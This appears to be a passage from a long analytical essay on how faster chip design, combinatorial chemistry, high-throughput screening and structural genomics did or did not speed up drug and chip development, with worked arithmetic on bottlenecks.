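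Cheng and colleagues also found that the score poorly predicted the quality of finished designs. They compared how it ranked layouts with how the finished designs ranked, using a correlation that is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.40 for the length of the final wiring, 0.32 for power and only 0.09 for the total amount by which signals arrived late. Drug researchers would say the score had low predictive validity. A program that optimises such a score faster may not produce better chips.

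Even if Google's claims about AlphaChip are right, it speeds up only one part of layout. It might make a chip smaller or faster, but engineers still have to verify the chip's logic and wait for the factory to make it.

### Language-model agents in design and verification

Language models can help with more stages of chip development. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) describes systems that write testbenches and turn specifications into assertions, precise statements that a simulator or a proof program can check. Conventional simulation and formal tools still make the final check, so the new systems save people work in preparing tests but do not make each test run faster.

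If an agent misreads the specification and then writes both the circuit and its tests, it may repeat the mistake in both, so the tests would miss it. Faulty specifications were already a common complaint among engineers and managers in the 2022 survey.

Other work tries to improve the design itself. In *Can Agents Design Better Chips with a Higher Level Abstraction?*, Ding, Sun and colleagues (2026) had agents start with a more abstract description of what a circuit should do, then refine the detailed version. Across 11 tasks, the resulting designs had an average 2.6-fold speedup over those that agents wrote directly in detail. This is a gain in the designs' performance, not in how soon engineers finished them. The tests used FPGAs, so no design had to be manufactured.

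Companies have taken up these tools quickly. In February 2026, the software maker Cadence announced an agent for both design and verification (cited in *LLMs in Digital EDA*, 2026). In the 2026 survey, 82.8% of participants reported using AI in verification beyond trials, but only 9.0% called it broadly integrated, according to Verification Academy's *AI in Functional Verification*. The survey's definition of AI included older machine-learning methods. Finding the causes of errors was among the leading uses, a sensible target because verification engineers spend more time debugging than on anything else. The benefits participants reported most often were better productivity and faster debugging. First-silicon success was at its lowest in the same survey, but nobody knows what it would have been without the tools.

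OpenAI reports a faster project, in which Jalapeño, an AI chip it developed with Broadcom, went from initial design to tape-out in nine months with help from OpenAI's own models. The nine-month figure alone doesn't show how much the models contributed, since reused design blocks or a large team could also explain the speed.

Adding six months for manufacture would bring such a project to 15 months. If verification took half of the other nine months and better agents halved that time, the total would fall to 12.75 months, a 1.18-fold speedup. If agents did all nine months of work instantly, the speedup would be 2.5-fold. If the chip also needed a second six-month manufacturing run, the total would fall from 21 months to 12, a 1.75-fold speedup.

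## Combinatorial chemistry: making compounds faster, from the 1980s

Until the 1980s, medicinal chemists made compounds one at a time. At each step, they ran a reaction, isolated the product and checked that it was the right molecule. Combinatorial chemistry methods make many compounds at once by joining a common set of parts in different combinations. Faster chip design had let companies make larger chips, which customers bought, but making compounds faster only gives drug developers more compounds, and they already discard nearly all of the ones they have.

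### From single compounds to millions

The methods grew out of solid-phase synthesis, which the American biochemist Bruce Merrifield published in 1963 as a way to make peptides, short chains of amino acids. The chemist fixes the first amino acid to a tiny plastic bead and adds a large excess of the second. Each new amino acid carries a removable chemical cap, so only one can join the chain at a time. The chemist washes away the leftovers, removes the cap and adds the third amino acid. At the end, a strong acid cuts the finished peptide off the bead. Because washing replaces the slow purification between steps, a machine can carry out most of the synthesis.

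In the 1980s the Hungarian chemist Árpád Furka devised split-and-pool synthesis, which puts a different peptide on each bead without making each one separately. Suppose a chemist has 20 building blocks. She divides a batch of beads among 20 vessels and adds a different block to each. Then she washes the beads, mixes them all, divides them among the 20 vessels again and adds a second block. After five rounds she has run 20 × 5 = 100 reactions, and the beads carry up to 20^5 = 3.2 million different products. Making the same products separately, at five reactions each, would take 16 million reactions.

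Each round adds 20 reactions but multiplies the number of possible products by 20. Each bead visits only one vessel per round, so in principle it carries many copies of a single compound. Chance determines which compound it carries. If the chemist starts with 3.2 million beads, about 37% of the possible compounds will be missing and others will appear more than once. With three times as many beads, only about 5% will be missing.

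The average chemist's output rose much less than this arithmetic might suggest, but the increase was still large. *Diagnosing the Decline in Pharmaceutical R&D Efficiency* (Scannell, Blanckley and colleagues, 2012) estimated that the number of drug-like compounds a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold over the 1980s and 1990s. With an increase of that size, a chemist who once made 50 compounds a year could make 40,000.

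### Expectations and money

Many medicinal chemists disliked the approach at first. Joseph Hogan, who founded the combinatorial chemistry company ArQule, recalled in MIT Technology Review's *Winning Combinations* (1998) that they found it inelegant and ugly compared with designing a molecule and painstakingly making it. Another objection was that stomach enzymes break down peptides. Attitudes changed after researchers showed that similar methods could make small organic molecules like those in most drugs.

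By the early 1990s, start-ups with hundreds of millions of dollars from investors were trying to build compound libraries as large as those big drug companies had accumulated over a century. Glaxo Wellcome and Merck also started programmes and signed deals with start-ups. Industry leaders predicted faster discovery, and companies retrained and hired chemists for the new work, according to The Scientist's *Drug, Biotech Firms Beginning To Embrace Combinatorial Chemistry*.

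Around 2000, many people expected combinatorial chemistry and automated testing to produce scores of drug candidates and fill company pipelines, as Dimond recalled in GEN. Some thought drug companies could stop looking for medicines in plants and microbes. Newman and Cragg (2014), in *Natural Products as Drugs and Leads to Drugs*, reported that people had been telling them for 15 to 20 years that natural products were passé.

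Drug Discovery Online (1999) reported that the capital markets had recently done little to fund library companies. Large drug firms had once offered royalties on future drugs for access to the technology, but they increasingly licensed libraries without royalties or built their own facilities. Desai, a researcher at Virginia Commonwealth University's pharmacy school, later told the journalist Otrompke that the industry had expected a molecule every two months (presumably one worth developing), but that chemists had managed a few a year.

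### Problems with the compounds

Speaking about new materials, Gregory Petsko, a chemist who advised ArQule, said in the MIT Technology Review article that making 100,000 compounds at once matters little if someone must test them one by one. Drug companies, however, already had rapid tests, according to the same article. Their more immediate problem was the compounds themselves.

A pooled library is a mixture, so a chemist who finds that it has a useful effect still has to work out which compound is responsible. In the example above, she could leave the last 20 vessels unmixed. Each would hold up to 160,000 compounds that share a final building block. She would test the 20 mixtures, pick the most active and remake that part of the library, keeping compounds with different fourth blocks separate. The new mixtures would contain 8,000 compounds each. Five rounds of 20 tests should identify one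 compound out of 3.2 million.

Testing large mixtures works much better in theory than in practice, because each compound is so dilute. If a mixture of 160,000 compounds has a total concentration of one millimole per litre, each compound is present at about six nanomoles per litre. A typical early hit might need a concentration 160 times higher to have a measurable effect. The test could therefore miss a promising compound, and the most active mixture might contain only many weak compounds whose effects add up.

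Impurities made the results still harder to interpret. Washing removes leftover reagents but not the chains that failed to react, because these remain fixed to the bead. If 90% of chains react properly at each of five steps, only 0.9^5, or 59%, end up as the intended product. At 99% per step, 95% do. A test may respond to a by-product, and the chemist then remakes the intended compound and finds it inactive.

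Adding building blocks also makes molecules heavier. A chain of five amino acids, chosen at random from the usual 20, weighs about 610 daltons on average (a hydrogen atom weighs about one). A drug taken as a pill has to dissolve in the gut and then cross the gut wall, and large or greasy molecules often fail to do one or the other.

Christopher Lipinski and colleagues at Pfizer turned this problem into a set of rules in 1997, after studying compounds that had got as far as Phase II trials. They found that poor absorption was more likely when a molecule had any of these features:

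- a weight above 500 daltons
- a logP above 5, which means that it is more than 100,000 times as concentrated in octanol, an oily alcohol, as in water when the two liquids are in contact
- more than five groups that can donate a hydrogen bond, a weak attraction between molecules
- more than ten atoms that can accept one

Chemists call this the rule of five because the limits are all multiples of five. They could apply it to a structure before making it, which made it easy to keep unpromising compounds out of a library. Lipinski's group also found that leads from automated testing tended to be heavier, greasier and less soluble than older ones.

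The rules concern absorption, not whether a drug will work. Lipinski exempted natural products and molecules that the body actively carries across its membranes. *Natural Products as Sources of New Drugs over the Nearly Four Decades* (Newman and Cragg, 2020) argues that synthetic chemists still ignore these exceptions. It cites a study of 12 oral drugs, approved in the US from 2014 to 2016, that weighed between 531 and 894 daltons, so a company that applied the weight limit strictly would have rejected all of them.

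The compounds in a library also tended to resemble one another. Few reactions work with nearly every building block under the same conditions, as making a library requires, so chemists relied heavily on those that did, such as the reaction that links amino acids. A million compounds made this way can be much less varied than a million from other sources, and even a varied million would be a tiny sample of the drug-like molecules that could exist. BioCentury's *Reinventing chemistry* gives the simplicity of the structures as a main reason the first library companies failed, since their products quickly became commodities.

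Companies responded by making fewer compounds and choosing them more carefully. *Will Combinatorial Chemistry Keep Its Promise?* (Carroll, 2005) described biotechnology firms replacing their diverse libraries with smaller, targeted ones. Newman and Cragg report that libraries now usually contain between 100 and a little over 3,000 compounds, often with structural features borrowed from natural products.

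### Counting the approved drugs

Newman and Cragg, both from the US National Cancer Institute, have regularly traced the origins of newly approved drugs. They look for "de novo" combinatorial drugs, which began in a combinatorial library instead of as variations on a known active compound. An early edition of their count found none. *Natural products as sources of new drugs over the last 25 years*, their 2007 review, found one. Their 2020 review, which covers 1,881 drugs approved worldwide between 1981 and September 2019, found two in total, one of which they call "a little speculative".

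The clear case is sorafenib, a cancer drug from Bayer that US regulators approved in 2005. The review also names ataluren, which the EU approved in 2014. A third drug, vemurafenib, came from a related method in which chemists find small fragments that bind to the target and build a larger molecule from them. Newman and Cragg include it in one passage and count it separately in another, so the total is two or three, depending on the definition.

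Two out of 1,881 makes the method look worse than it was. The 1,881 include vaccines and large biological molecules, which these libraries could not have supplied. Many of the other drugs were approved too early to have come from the method. If development takes 13 years, a compound first made in 1992 would reach patients in about 2005, so the method had only the last 15 of the 39 years to produce approved drugs. Newman and Cragg, who advocate natural products, can also count only the origins that companies disclose. But these limitations don't explain the gap between two or three drugs and the scores of candidates that people expected, unless a great many of those candidates failed in trials.

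A more serious objection is that the count leaves out what the method did best, which was improving leads chemists already had. Once chemists have a lead, they want to know how small changes affect it. Testing every combination of ten chemical groups at each of two positions takes 100 compounds. Automated equipment can make these side by side in separate wells, so they don't have to be separated from a mixture, and each has a fair chance of being active because it resembles a compound that is. Newman and Cragg themselves call the method "without par" for this purpose and credit it with helping to improve many recently approved drugs.

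Whether those drugs count as successes for combinatorial chemistry depends partly on the definition. Derek Lowe, a drug chemist who writes for Chemistry World, would not call making a focused series of variants true combinatorial chemistry, although it uses the same techniques. By his definition, the original idea largely failed in the 1990s but left behind some very good equipment.

That equipment could save only part of the roughly three years before the first human trial. Any large gain had to come from fewer candidates failing in trials, but trial success rates have not risen.

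### DNA-encoded libraries

In 1992, Sydney Brenner and Richard Lerner proposed keeping track of the compounds in a mixture by attaching each one to a strand of DNA that records how the chemist made it. Corrigan, Allinson and Docherty (2026) write in *On-DNA photochemical methods for expanding DNA-encoded library (DEL) chemical space* that the cost and labour of reading DNA held the idea back for years. Faster chemistry therefore had to wait for better ways to read DNA.

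To make a DNA-encoded library, a chemist uses split-and-pool synthesis but, after adding a building block to a vessel, also adds a short piece of DNA that identifies the block. With 100 blocks and three rounds, 300 chemical reactions produce a million compounds, each with its own tag. The chemist then mixes the library with the target protein and washes away everything that does not stick. An enzyme makes many copies of the remaining tags, and a sequencing machine reads them. Because DNA is easy to copy, the chemist can detect a compound even when the mixture contains very little of it.

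*A tailored CoA ligase–N-acyltransferase cascade for on-DNA amide bond formation* reports that such libraries typically contain between a million and a billion compounds and that nearly all major drug companies use them.

Several of the old problems remain. DNA tolerates only mild conditions: at least one-fifth water, low concentrations, no strong acids and generally no more than 80 °C. This rules out much of ordinary chemistry, and the remaining reactions tend to produce flat molecules. Extra rounds produce more compounds but also more impurities and heavier molecules, so chemists usually stop at two or three. X-Chem (2026), a company that sells these screens, now argues that balanced chemical properties matter more than the size of a library. The test detects only whether a compound binds to a protein, not whether it can treat a disease.

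The libraries have nevertheless produced compounds good enough to try in people:

| Compound | Company | Intended use | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSK2256294 | GSK | Several, including complications of brain haemorrhage | Two early Phase II trials |
| GSK2982772 | GSK | Inflammatory diseases | Limited benefit in patients |
| X-165 | X-Chem | Lung scarring | Cleared for Phase I in 2019 |
| AMG 193 | Amgen | Cancers that lack a particular gene | Phase I results |
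| Zovegalisib | Relay Therapeutics | Breast cancer | Phase III since July 2025 |

GSK acquired the technology when it bought Praecis Pharmaceuticals in 2007, according to Charles River's *1 in 800 Million*. Corrigan and colleagues trace GSK2982772 to a library of 7.7 billion compounds, while Charles River infers that the library held 800 million. *From (Tool)Bench to Bedside* describes an early compound in the series that was at least 200 times weaker against the mouse and rat versions of its target than against the human one, and chemists had to explore many more variants before they had a drug candidate. In trials, patients tolerated GSK2982772 and it acted on its target, but it did little for their diseases, a problem that a larger library would not have solved.

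The cancer drugs look more promising. Mukund (2025), in *AMG193*, traces Amgen's compound to hits from a DNA-encoded library. *MTAP Deletion as a Therapeutic Vulnerability in Cancer* gives results from a Phase I trial of the compound in 80 patients, in which tumours shrank substantially in 21.4% of those on the higher doses. Zovegalisib also began with a DNA-encoded library. Targeted Oncology (2026) covered an early trial in which patients took it with an established hormone drug, and tumours shrank in 15 of the 35 with measurable disease. Relay Therapeutics (2025) plans to run the Phase III trial at more than 250 centres.

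Companies keep many of their projects secret, so outsiders don't know how many candidates these libraries have produced. X-Chem claims eight from its own libraries. The timeline in Corrigan and colleagues' review, published in September 2026, includes no approved drug. Zovegalisib might be approved, but a drug that enters Phase III has about an even chance of reaching the market at the average success rates in Chancellor's data.

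## High-throughput screening: testing compounds faster, from the 1990s

Many of the compounds that chemists made in bulk in the 1990s went into company libraries for high-throughput screening, in which robots test hundreds of thousands of compounds or more against one target within weeks. Scannell, Blanckley and colleagues reported in 2012 that the cost of testing a library against a protein had fallen tenfold since the mid-1990s.

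Screening speed rose by much more than that. In the early 1900s, Paul Ehrlich's group made 900 compounds and tested them in rabbits infected with syphilis. Compound 606 became the drug Salvarsan, according to *Phenotypic Screening in C. elegans*, a review of screening in worms. Scannell and colleagues put the older pace at about 1,000 compounds in five years, or four a week. A company can now screen millions of compounds in a few months, according to *On drug discovery against infectious diseases and academic medicinal chemistry contributions*. This comparison overstates the gain from automation, because the older figure includes the time chemists spent making each compound, while a modern screen uses compounds already in storage.

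### The steps of a screening campaign

Suppose a company wants to block an enzyme (a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction) that a harmful bacterium needs to survive. Biologists copy the enzyme's gene into a laboratory microbe, which makes the enzyme in bulk, and then they purify it. If they can't make the enzyme this way, or can't measure what it does, the screening project stops there.

Next, they build an assay, a test with a signal that a machine can read. For instance, they might mix the enzyme with a substance that glows when the enzyme cuts it. If the mixture stays dark after they add a compound, the compound may have blocked the enzyme.

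The team then shrinks the assay to fit plastic plates with tiny wells, each holding one test. Early plates had 96 wells, while *Current Screening Methodologies in Drug Discovery for Selected Human Diseases* describes screens on plates with 384 or 1,536. A million compounds fill 10,417 of the 96-well plates but only 651 of the largest. If a robot handles 100 plates a day, the job takes one week instead of 15 weeks. Smaller wells also save protein, which is often expensive. At 100 microlitres per test, a million tests use 100 litres of solution, but at five microlitres they use only five litres.

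In the main run, the robot tests every compound once, at a single concentration, and most do nothing. Suppose 500 of the million compounds block the enzyme and the assay detects 400 of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.5% of the compounds that don't, there will be about 5,000 false hits, more than 12 for every real hit.

Repeating the test removes most random errors. At the same error rate, only about 25 of the 5,000 would be flagged again. But some compounds give a false result in the same assay every time, perhaps because they absorb the light it relies on or form clumps that block proteins indiscriminately. Biologists catch these compounds by running another assay that uses a different signal and by checking whether they also block unrelated enzymes.

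Researchers test the surviving compounds at a range of concentrations to find each one's IC50, the concentration that cuts the enzyme's activity by half. Chemists check that each sample still contains the compound on its label, since stored compounds can break down. Finally, they group the hits by structure and choose a few they think they can improve.

GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) followed a similar sequence when it looked for drugs against *Shigella*, a bacterium that causes severe gut infections, but it used living bacteria instead of a purified enzyme. *The repurposing of Tebipenem pivoxil as alternative therapy for severe gastrointestinal infections* reports that the company tested about 1.7 million compounds from its collection, plus about 4,000 chosen because they were known to act on bacteria. Researchers retested the hits, kept those that worked at low concentrations and tried them on two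 strains from patients. This left 2,269 compounds, or about one in 750. The paper proposes tebipenem pivoxil, an existing antibiotic, as a treatment.

### Bulk testing and directed search

Scannell and colleagues doubted that high-throughput screening was a better way to find drugs than the slower method it replaced. A typical library holds about 10^6 compounds, while estimates of the number of possible drug-like chemotypes, or basic chemical structures, run from 10^26 to 10^62. A library therefore covers at most one in 10^20 of them, and a library ten times larger would still cover at most one in 10^19.

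In the older method, a chemist began with a compound that had some useful effect, changed it, tested the new version and used the result to decide what to make next. A simplified example shows why this can work so well. Suppose a molecule has ten positions and a chemist can put any of 20 chemical groups at each, which gives 20^10, or about ten trillion, possible versions. Suppose also that the best group at each position doesn't depend on the groups at the others.

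The chemist can start with any of the ten trillion molecules, try the other 19 groups at the first position, keep the best, and repeat this at each of the other positions. She finds the best molecule after making 191, which would take about a year at the older rate. A company that tests a million molecules chosen at random will most likely find one with the best group at six of the ten positions.

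In real molecules, the best group at one position often depends on what is next to it, so the chemist has to go back over positions she has already settled. With 1,000 compounds, she could make about five passes. She may also end up with a molecule that no single change improves, even though a much better one exists. Chip designers used simulated annealing to get around this problem in layouts, but a program can try a bad layout in an instant, while a chemist may spend weeks on a bad molecule.

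Directed search also needs a starting compound with measurable activity, and screening can provide one when chemists have no other lead. Companies then improve the hits by directed search, as before. It is therefore fairer to compare projects that begin with a screen to projects that begin with a compound already known to have a useful effect in a living body.

The kind of test also matters. A compound that cured Ehrlich's rabbits had to reach the infection, kill the microbe and leave the rabbit alive. A chemist who used such a test selected for all three properties at once with each round of changes. A test on a purified enzyme in a well shows only whether a compound blocks that enzyme.

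### GlaxoSmithKline's search for antibiotics

Antibiotics offered what looked like an ideal use for the new machinery. Biologists published the first complete genome of a bacterium in 1995, and companies could suddenly list every gene that might encode a target. Payne, Gwynn and colleagues (2007), in *Drugs for bad bugs*, describe how GSK evaluated more than 300 genes and ran 70 screening campaigns over seven years. *Rapid Analysis of Pharmacology for Infectious Diseases* gives the numbers at each step:

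| Step | Number |
|---|---|
| Genes evaluated | more than 300 |
| Genes shown to be essential to the bacterium | 160 |
| Targets screened against GSK's compound collection | 70 |
| Screens that produced hits | 16 |
| Screens that led to a lead | 5 |

In *Addressing the challenges of antibacterial discovery and development* (2014), Patrick Vallance, who then ran GSK's drug research, compared this 7% success rate with an industry average of 80% for all types of disease. He gives no source for the average, but at that rate GSK would have had 56 leads instead of five. Pfizer had done no better, with four leads from 62 campaigns. If the average is even roughly right, screening usually produced leads, and antibiotics were an exception.

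Most of GSK's campaigns tested compounds on isolated enzymes. Compounds that pass such a test often have no effect on whole bacteria. *A High-Throughput Screen Identifies a New Natural Product with Broad-Spectrum Antibacterial Activity* explains that they may fail to get in, the bacterium may pump them out, or its own products may inactivate them. Gram-negative bacteria, such as *E. coli*, are especially hard to enter because they have an extra outer membrane. Lewis (2013), in *Platforms for Antibiotic Discovery*, partly blames poor penetration for the failure of this approach to finding antibiotics.

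The libraries were also a poor place to look. *Antibacterial Discovery*, a review of the field, calls it a "fatal assumption" that they contained anything like an antibiotic. Antibiotics are often large and too complicated for chemists to make, while many library compounds repelled water too strongly to be absorbed well or to enter Gram-negative bacteria. *Challenges of Antibacterial Discovery* (Silver, 2011) agrees that the libraries needed improvement but criticises the choice of targets too. Even an enzyme that is essential to a bacterium can be a bad target if bacteria quickly become resistant to drugs against it.

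Faster screening would not have solved any of these problems. If GSK's robots had been ten times faster, the company would have tested the same compounds on the same enzymes and found the same five leads sooner.

### Screening living bacteria

One remedy is to go back to testing compounds on whole bacteria. Researchers found the antibiotics of the mid-20th century by checking whether bacteria grew, and often worked out how the drugs acted only years later, according to *Brief Overview of Approaches and Challenges in New Antibiotic Development*. Any compound that stops growth in this test can already act on a target in a living bacterium.

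*48,015 → 0* (Rex and Bradford, 2024) describes a recent screen by GARDP, a non-profit that develops antibiotics. Its scientists obtained 48,015 compounds from three Japanese drug companies and tested them on drug-resistant strains of two Gram-negative bacteria. They had chosen most of the compounds using rules about which molecules can enter such bacteria and stay there. Only two hits held up on further testing, and neither was good enough to become a lead.

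The library was small, and the scientists had picked some of the hardest bacteria to kill. Still, the result suggests that a more realistic test may reveal failures earlier without producing more successes. That has some value, because it keeps chemists from spending years improving compounds that can't get into the bacterium. Rex and Bradford say it is fairly easy to find compounds that kill bacteria, but very hard to find ones that also behave like drugs.

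US regulators approved 29 new antibiotics in the 1980s but only nine in the 2000s, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *A Scientific Roadmap for Antibiotic Discovery* (2016). Pew attributes the fall partly to regulation and to poor financial returns, which drove large companies out of the field. Screening did not cause the fall, but did little to reverse it. Rex and Bradford cite a review of the antibiotics approved since 2000, of which only the tuberculosis drug bedaquiline came from a screen.

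A 2024 review that Rex and Bradford cite covers drugs under development against Gram-negative bacteria. None of the compounds in Phase II or III had a new type of chemical structure. A few in Phase I came from high-throughput screens.

### Where new drugs came from

The antibiotic programmes added to a wider argument about whether drug companies should have organised research around targets. In target-based screening, researchers choose a protein and then look for compounds that act on it. In phenotypic screening, they look for compounds that change a cell, tissue or animal in a useful way, and may not know the target until much later. Either kind can be fast or slow; GSK's *Shigella* campaign, for example, was both phenotypic and high-throughput.

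*How were new medicines discovered?* (Swinney and Anthony, 2011) traced the origins of 259 drugs that US regulators approved from 1999 to 2008, concentrating on the 75 first-in-class drugs, which worked in a way no earlier drug did. Fifty of these were small molecules, the kind found in compound libraries. Phenotypic screening produced 28 of the 50 and target-based work only 17, although companies had by then invested heavily in targets. Some people therefore wondered whether the move to target-based research had helped cause the industry's declining productivity.

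Among follower drugs, which act like an earlier drug, the order was reversed, with 83 from target-based screening and 30 from phenotypic screening. This makes sense if the hard part is knowing which target to choose. Once one drug has shown that blocking a protein helps patients, a fast test on that protein is a good way to find another drug.

Eder and colleagues (2014), in *The discovery of first-in-class drugs*, objected that target-based methods were too recent for their full effect to show in approvals by 2008. They extended the period to 2013 and found that 78 of 113 first-in-class drugs came from target-based work. *Complementary Approaches to Existing Target Based Drug Discovery* compares the two studies and breaks down the later one:

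| Origin in Eder and colleagues' count | Drugs |
|---|---|
| Target-based, small molecules | 45 |
| Target-based, biologics (large molecules such as antibodies) | 33 |
| Chemocentric | 25 |
| Phenotypic screening | 8 |

A chemocentric project starts from a compound with a known effect, much as the older directed search did. Eder and colleagues counted such projects separately from phenotypic screening, which is one reason their phenotypic total is so much lower than Swinney and Anthony's. Adding the two categories gives 33 drugs found without first choosing a target, against 45 target-based small molecules. Target-based drugs still lead, but by much less than 78 to eight. This comparison excludes biologics because compound libraries don't contain them, so they aren't evidence about compound screening.

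Neither count can show which method works better, because both leave out the projects that failed. Suppose companies start 80 target-based projects, which yield four drugs, and 20 phenotypic projects, which yield three. Most of the new drugs come from target-based work, but a phenotypic project is three times as likely to succeed. Comparing the methods would require knowing how many projects of each kind companies started and how much they spent on them.

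Both studies also provide only limited evidence about high-throughput screening, because many of the target-based successes must have begun before companies screened libraries on an industrial scale. *Complementary Approaches* gives typical development times of about 20 years for target-based drugs and 25 for the others. On that schedule, a target-based project that began with a robotic screen in 1995 would produce an approved drug in about 2015, after the period covered by either study.

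### The slow work after a hit

In most diseases, screening does seem to supply leads, so the delay has moved to the chemistry that follows. *On drug discovery against infectious diseases* reports that screens take a few months, while making just a handful of variants to improve a hit can take months if the chemistry is unfamiliar. Chemists may have to make thousands of variants, and each batch is then tested further for its effects on the target, its toxicity and how the body handles it. Automated synthesis helps when the reactions are routine. But chemists can't decide what to make next until they have the results of the last batch, so adding robots to the original screen doesn't shorten the cycle.

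GSK's antibiotic gepotidacin shows how long this work can take. Vallance's account begins in 1998, when GSK's chemists already had a type of compound that killed bacteria in a new way but posed a risk to the heart. They spent years removing one safety problem after another. Three successive compounds killed bacteria well, worked in early tests and passed the first toxicity checks, but GSK dropped them over risks that included damage to genes, the liver, the testes and the eyes. A fourth, GSK2140944, passed a three-month toxicity study. The chemical database of EMBL-EBI, a European bioinformatics institute, identifies it as gepotidacin. US regulators approved it for urinary tract infections in March 2025 (Boggs, 2025, *FDA clears new class of antibiotic with nod for GSK's Blujepa*), 27 years after Vallance's account begins.

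Even in an ordinary project, screening takes up too little of the total time for its speed to matter much. If screening takes six months of a 13-year project, making it instantaneous would speed up the whole project by a factor of only 1.04. As with faster synthesis, any larger gain would have to come from fewer failures later on.

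## Mass production of protein structures, from 2000

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and other molecules bind to it only where they fit. Chemists can screen compounds against a protein without knowing its shape, but if they know it, they can see where a drug might block the protein and how to change a hit from the screen so that it fits better. A news feature in Science (2008) gives the example of HIV protease, an enzyme the AIDS virus needs. Knowing its structure led to the first protease inhibitors, the drugs that block it.

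Finding a protein's structure could take years. In the early 1990s, Andrzej Joachimiak and six colleagues at Yale spent more than two years on GroEL, a large protein that helps other proteins fold. From 2000 to 2015, the US government funded the Protein Structure Initiative, an attempt to mass-produce structures. Structures became cheaper, but biologists had little use for most of them at the time. The largest benefit may have come years later, through software trained to predict structures.

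### From gene to structure

Most known structures come from X-ray crystallography. As in a drug screen, biologists first copy the protein's gene into a microbe (cloning). The microbe makes the protein (expression), and the biologists purify it. The protein has to be soluble, but many proteins clump together when a microbe makes them in bulk. The biologists then mix the pure protein with salts and other chemicals, hoping its molecules will stack into a regular crystal. They can't reliably predict which mixture will work, so they try many.

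A single molecule scatters X-rays too weakly to measure. A crystal holds an enormous number of copies in the same few orientations, and together they produce a pattern of spots. Each spot corresponds to a wave of electron density running through the crystal, and the sum of all the waves gives the density at any point r:

ρ(r) = (1/V) Σ |F| cos(2π h·r − φ)

Here V is the volume of the crystal's repeating unit, h gives the direction and spacing of a wave, |F| is the wave's strength, and φ is its phase, which determines where its crests lie. The brightness of a spot gives |F|, but the detector does not record φ. Crystallographers have to get the phases another way, often by estimating them from a similar protein whose structure is already known. Once they have a map of the density, they fit the chain of amino acids into it.

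A second method, nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), works on proteins in solution and needs no crystal, but it suits mainly small proteins.

### The Protein Structure Initiative

Nobody planned to run this process on every protein. Proteins with similar sequences usually fold in similar ways, so a computer can use the structure of one family member to build approximate structures, called homology models, for its relatives. *Expectations from structural genomics* (Brenner and Levitt, 2000) described the aim as an experimental structure or a good model for every protein in all completed genomes.

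The National Institute of General Medical Sciences (NIGMS), a US government funder, ran the initiative in three phases:

| Phase | Main aim | Total structures by its end |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, 2000–2005 | Build automated pipelines | over 1,100 |
| Production, 2005–2010 | Solve many new kinds of protein | over 4,800 |
| PSI:Biology, 2010–2015 | Study proteins of biological interest | about 6,900 |

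The first two totals come from *Structural genomics and the Protein Data Bank* (Michalska and Joachimiak, 2021), and the last from *20 years of crystal hits*. Michalska and Joachimiak give a final total of more than 9,400, but the counts for the centres their table lists as funded by the initiative add up to about 6,900.

The centres had to automate many different steps, whereas genome projects could concentrate on reading DNA. Robots purified proteins, set up crystallisation trials and mounted crystals in the X-ray beam, and software turned the measurements into structures. By 2008, the Midwest centre, which Joachimiak ran, was producing about 180 structures a year, or one every two days. He estimated that a protein as difficult as GroEL would still take his centre about two months.

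### Where proteins dropped out

One of the large centres, the Northeast Structural Genomics Consortium, kept a running count of how far each protein got. NESG (2016) gives these totals:

| Stage reached | Proteins | Share of those cloned |
|---|---|---|
| Cloned | 25,924 | 100% |
| Expressed | 18,992 | 73% |
| Soluble | 13,946 | 54% |
| Purified | 6,493 | 25% |
| Structure solved by X-ray or NMR | 1,061 | 4% |

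Other centres had similar success rates. In the third phase, the four large centres together cloned 38,724 proteins, purified 10,133 and solved the structures of 1,315, or 3.4% of those cloned, according to figures from the PSI:Biology Network (2017).

Some of the losses were deliberate, because NESG tried to purify only 8,691 of its soluble proteins. It succeeded with three-quarters of those. It ran automated crystal screening on 2,845 proteins, saw a first sign of crystals in 1,480 and ended with 608 X-ray structures.

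As with Amdahl's law, the gain from improving one stage is limited. If a stage passes a fraction r of the proteins it receives, making it perfect multiplies the final output by at most 1/r, provided the rescued proteins do as well in later stages as the others. For NESG, making every cloned protein soluble would have given at most 1.9 times as many structures. Getting crystals from every protein screened would have given at most 1.9 times as many X-ray structures, and solving every protein that showed a first crystal would have given at most 2.4 times as many. First crystals are often too small or too disordered to use, so much of the loss between first crystal and structure is probably also due to problems with crystallisation. Collecting X-ray data faster would not have made any of these proteins dissolve or crystallise.

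*Naegleria fowleri* describes a later project, part of a similar programme for infectious diseases, that studied proteins from a deadly amoeba. It shows more clearly how many proteins were lost at each step. Of the 133 proteins cloned, 51 never became soluble, 18 more did not reach high purity and another 35 did not crystallise. Only ten were lost after crystallising, and 19 yielded structures.

Experts disagreed about which stage was the biggest obstacle. NIGMS's *Report of the Protein Structure Initiative Assessment Panel* (2007) called production of soluble material the narrowest bottleneck in structural biology. The Scientist's *Structural bio meeting folds* reports that Zygmunt Derewenda blamed crystallisation for the high cost of getting from a gene to a structure. NESG's figures partly support both views.

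The structures of the proteins that mattered most to medicine were also harder to solve. NESG solved structures for 5.1% of the proteins it cloned from bacteria and similar microbes, but only 2.9% of those it cloned for a project on human cancer. The two groups were about equally likely to be soluble, but the cancer proteins crystallised less often. Of those that did crystallise, only 22% led to an X-ray structure, compared with 43% of the microbial proteins that crystallised.

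### Cheaper structures and the supply of new ones

Chandonia and Brenner, who worked at one of the pilot centres, compared the centres with ordinary laboratories in *The Impact of Structural Genomics* (2006). An earlier estimate put the cost of a structure in an ordinary laboratory at $250,000 to $300,000. The centres averaged $211,000 per structure over the pilot phase and $138,000 in the last year studied, and the best centre got down to $67,000.

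The centres saved money partly by choosing smaller and simpler proteins. After adjusting for protein size, their costs in that last year were 66% to 85% of the ordinary figure, instead of 46% to 59%. The leading traditional laboratories were also far more cost-efficient than average. Tom Steitz's group, which worked out the structure of a large part of the cell's protein-making machinery, spent about $166,000 per structure. Because its structures contained many different protein chains, this came to $14,000 per chain, less than a quarter of the best centre's cost.

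By 2008, supporters estimated that each structure cost about $66,000, while the NIGMS panel estimated nearly $100,000. The panel put total spending on the first two phases at $765 million, some of it projected. Dividing that by 4,800 structures gives about $160,000 each, though that includes equipment and developing new tools.

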